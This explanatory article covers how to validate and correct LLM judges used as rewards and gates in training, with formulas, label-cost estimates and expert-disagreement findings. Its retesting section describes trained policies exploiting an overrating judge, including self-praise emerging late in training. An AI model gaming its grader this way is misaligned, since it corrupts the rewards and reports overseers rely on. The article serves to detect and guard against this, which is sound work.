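The response with the fabricated fact now scores 0. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so developers would often have to write the essential prohibitions themselves. The judge must also be able to check those prohibitions. SCOPE's judge, for example, isn't given the source document when it marks an answer, so a veto on fabrication would catch little.

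Vetoes make false rejections more damaging. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly applies each of them to 5% of good responses, it will reject about 23% of good responses, assuming the errors are independent. Vetoes can also remove the training signal, because if every attempt at a task triggers one, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Vetoes therefore suit a gate better than a reward early in training, when a heavy penalty may be a better choice for the reward. This follows from the formulas, and the right choice in practice would depend on the task.

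### Correcting an average score

When experts have measured a judge's errors, a developer can correct its average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical screening. Let p be the share of responses that the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of good responses that it passes, and $q_0$ the share of bad responses that it rejects. The estimated share of good responses is

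$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones. If 40% of a model's responses are good, the judge passes 54% of them (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3). The formula recovers the true share: (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4.

The correction fixes only the average. It doesn't show which accepted responses are bad, so it doesn't make a gate safer or an individual reward more accurate. It is useful for deciding whether a new version of a model is really better than the old one.

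Even that requires the judge's error rates to be the same for both versions. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good responses changes, as long as the error rates don't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in a judge's error rates between the models it was judging. Fiedler measured this with $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes everything. With Mistral Large as the judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to two models led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

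### Retesting on the trained policy

Fiedler compared different models, but training also changes a model, and it favours responses that the judge overrates. A judge's accuracy on the original policy's responses may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the trained policy's. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, a growing share of the newly credited criteria were false passes. They also compared their judges with medical and science experts, but used responses from two older GPT-4 models. That comparison showed that the judges could apply rubrics in general, but didn't test them on the trained policy's responses.

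Experts should therefore label a fresh sample of the policy's outputs during training and again before release. The sample should include many high-scoring responses, because exploitation of the judge would appear there first. One early retest isn't enough, since the self-praise in Wang and colleagues' experiments appeared only late in training. When to retest is a matter of judgement, but a sudden rise in reward, response length or the use of one phrase is a good reason to do it sooner.

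A replacement judge also needs to be tested. *MeditronFO* compared the scores that two HealthBench graders gave the same model and found that the difference between them varied with the type of criterion, so no single adjustment could convert one set of scores into the other. A threshold of 0.8 may therefore admit work of a different standard under the new judge than under the old one.

### When to refer a case to people

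Disagreement between judges can show which cases need human attention, much as differences between an agent's runs can signal failure. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority was right on 90.9% of those items and 63.1% of the rest. Sending every item with any disagreement to people would have meant reviewing 68% of the items by hand, and about 29 of the unanimous labels would still have been wrong.

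*Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method that Kohli describes, uses a single judge's confidence instead, with mathematical guarantees about how often the accepted verdicts match human ones. Such guarantees come from labelled examples, so they may not hold after training changes the responses. With either approach, people should also check a random sample of confident passes to find errors that the judges share, since those errors don't cause disagreement or low confidence. The sample should be larger when a missed error would do more harm.

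Predicting difficult cases from their text doesn't seem to work well. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict where physicians would disagree from features such as response length and the wording of the criterion. Their best model scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A system that refers only long or complicated-looking responses for human review would probably miss many of the cases that experts find hard.

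### What to do when experts disagree

It may seem unfair to hold a judge to experts' labels when the experts disagree. Physicians were divided on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, and their total scores for the same response differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where full marks are 1.

Much of this disagreement concerns borderline work. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the group of responses with the highest pass rates, compared with 38.5% in the lowest group, where fewer than half of the verdicts were passes. This difference is partly a result of calculating pass rates from the same verdicts, but a weaker pattern remained when they left out the verdict in question. A developer can therefore set strict limits on errors that nearly all experts recognise,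 and compare the judge with the spread of expert opinion on the rest.

Better test cases can also reduce disagreement a little. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Together, these factors explain only a small part of the variation, most of which was specific to the case. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4%, so replacing a few harsh or lenient experts would change little.

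It also matters which people supply the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, not just noise, so the two groups apparently valued different things. A judge's agreement with "humans" therefore means little unless the developer names the group and explains why its standard should apply.

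Some tasks have no settled standard. The legal annotators, whose agreement was 0.09, couldn't provide a dependable minimum for comprehensiveness, whatever the judge's score. But experts may still agree on narrower questions, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a plan exceeds its budget. A judge that passes a test on those questions can be used to accept or reject outputs on them. Its scores for overall quality can still help people sort drafts, but there would be no evidence to justify using them as a reward. If a community has chosen its own standard, the judge can be used to apply it, and the test then measures how faithfully the judge does so.

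### The cost of labels and the cost of errors

Expert labels are expensive, and the number a developer needs depends on the judge. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 for the corrected average. But the judge in that example passes 30% of all responses and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected share of good responses is zero. If half the model's responses were good, their formula would require about 650 labels with the same judge, split equally between good and bad responses. If the judge classified 95% of each kind correctly, about 120 would be enough.

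Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by first labelling a small pilot set of about ten good and ten bad responses, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. For a gate, most of the labels should usually go to bad responses. Developers can reuse the known-bad cases when they change judges if they keep those cases out of training and the judge's prompt, but they can't use old labels to show that the judge is accurate on a newly trained policy.

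Even with better statistical methods, people still have to label examples. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to self-play systems in which one model is both the judge and the model being evaluated.

Whether the labels are worth their cost depends on what an error would cost, and so does the limit on false passes. Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, f the judge's false-pass rate, C the cost of accepting a bad output, and H the cost of having a person review one output. If human review catches every bad output, and false rejections and the cost of running the judge are negligible, an automated gate is cheaper than full human review only if

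$$b\,f\,C < H$$

Suppose 20% of outputs are bad and the false-pass rate is 2%, the highest rate consistent with a perfect result on 150 known-bad cases. The gate accepts four bad outputs for every thousand it checks, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from one bad output is less than the cost of 250 reviews. At a false-pass rate of 10%, the limit is 50 reviews. The harm from a bad draft summary that someone will read anyway may be well below either limit, but the harm from a wrong dose or a deleted customer database would be far above both. A judge that supplies a reward needs a stricter limit than the formula suggests, because training reinforces whatever earned a false pass, which can raise both the share of bad outputs and the false-pass rate.
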